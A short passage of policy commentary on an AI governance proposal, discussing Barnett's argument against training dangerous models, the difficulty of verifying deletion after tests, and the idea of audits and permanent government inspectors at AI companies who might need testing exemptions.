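Supporters of strict bans would object to paragraph 6, arguing that a promise to destroy a catastrophic model after a test is worth very little if nobody can verify deletion. Barnett concludes that it would be "far less costly to avoid training dangerous models at all". Paragraph 2 applies this argument to training above the limit, but existing models still need testing. Barnett also wants governments to track what AI systems can do, and suggests outside audits and permanent inspectors at AI companies. If those inspectors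 needed to run a dangerous model to learn what it could do, they would need an exemption too.
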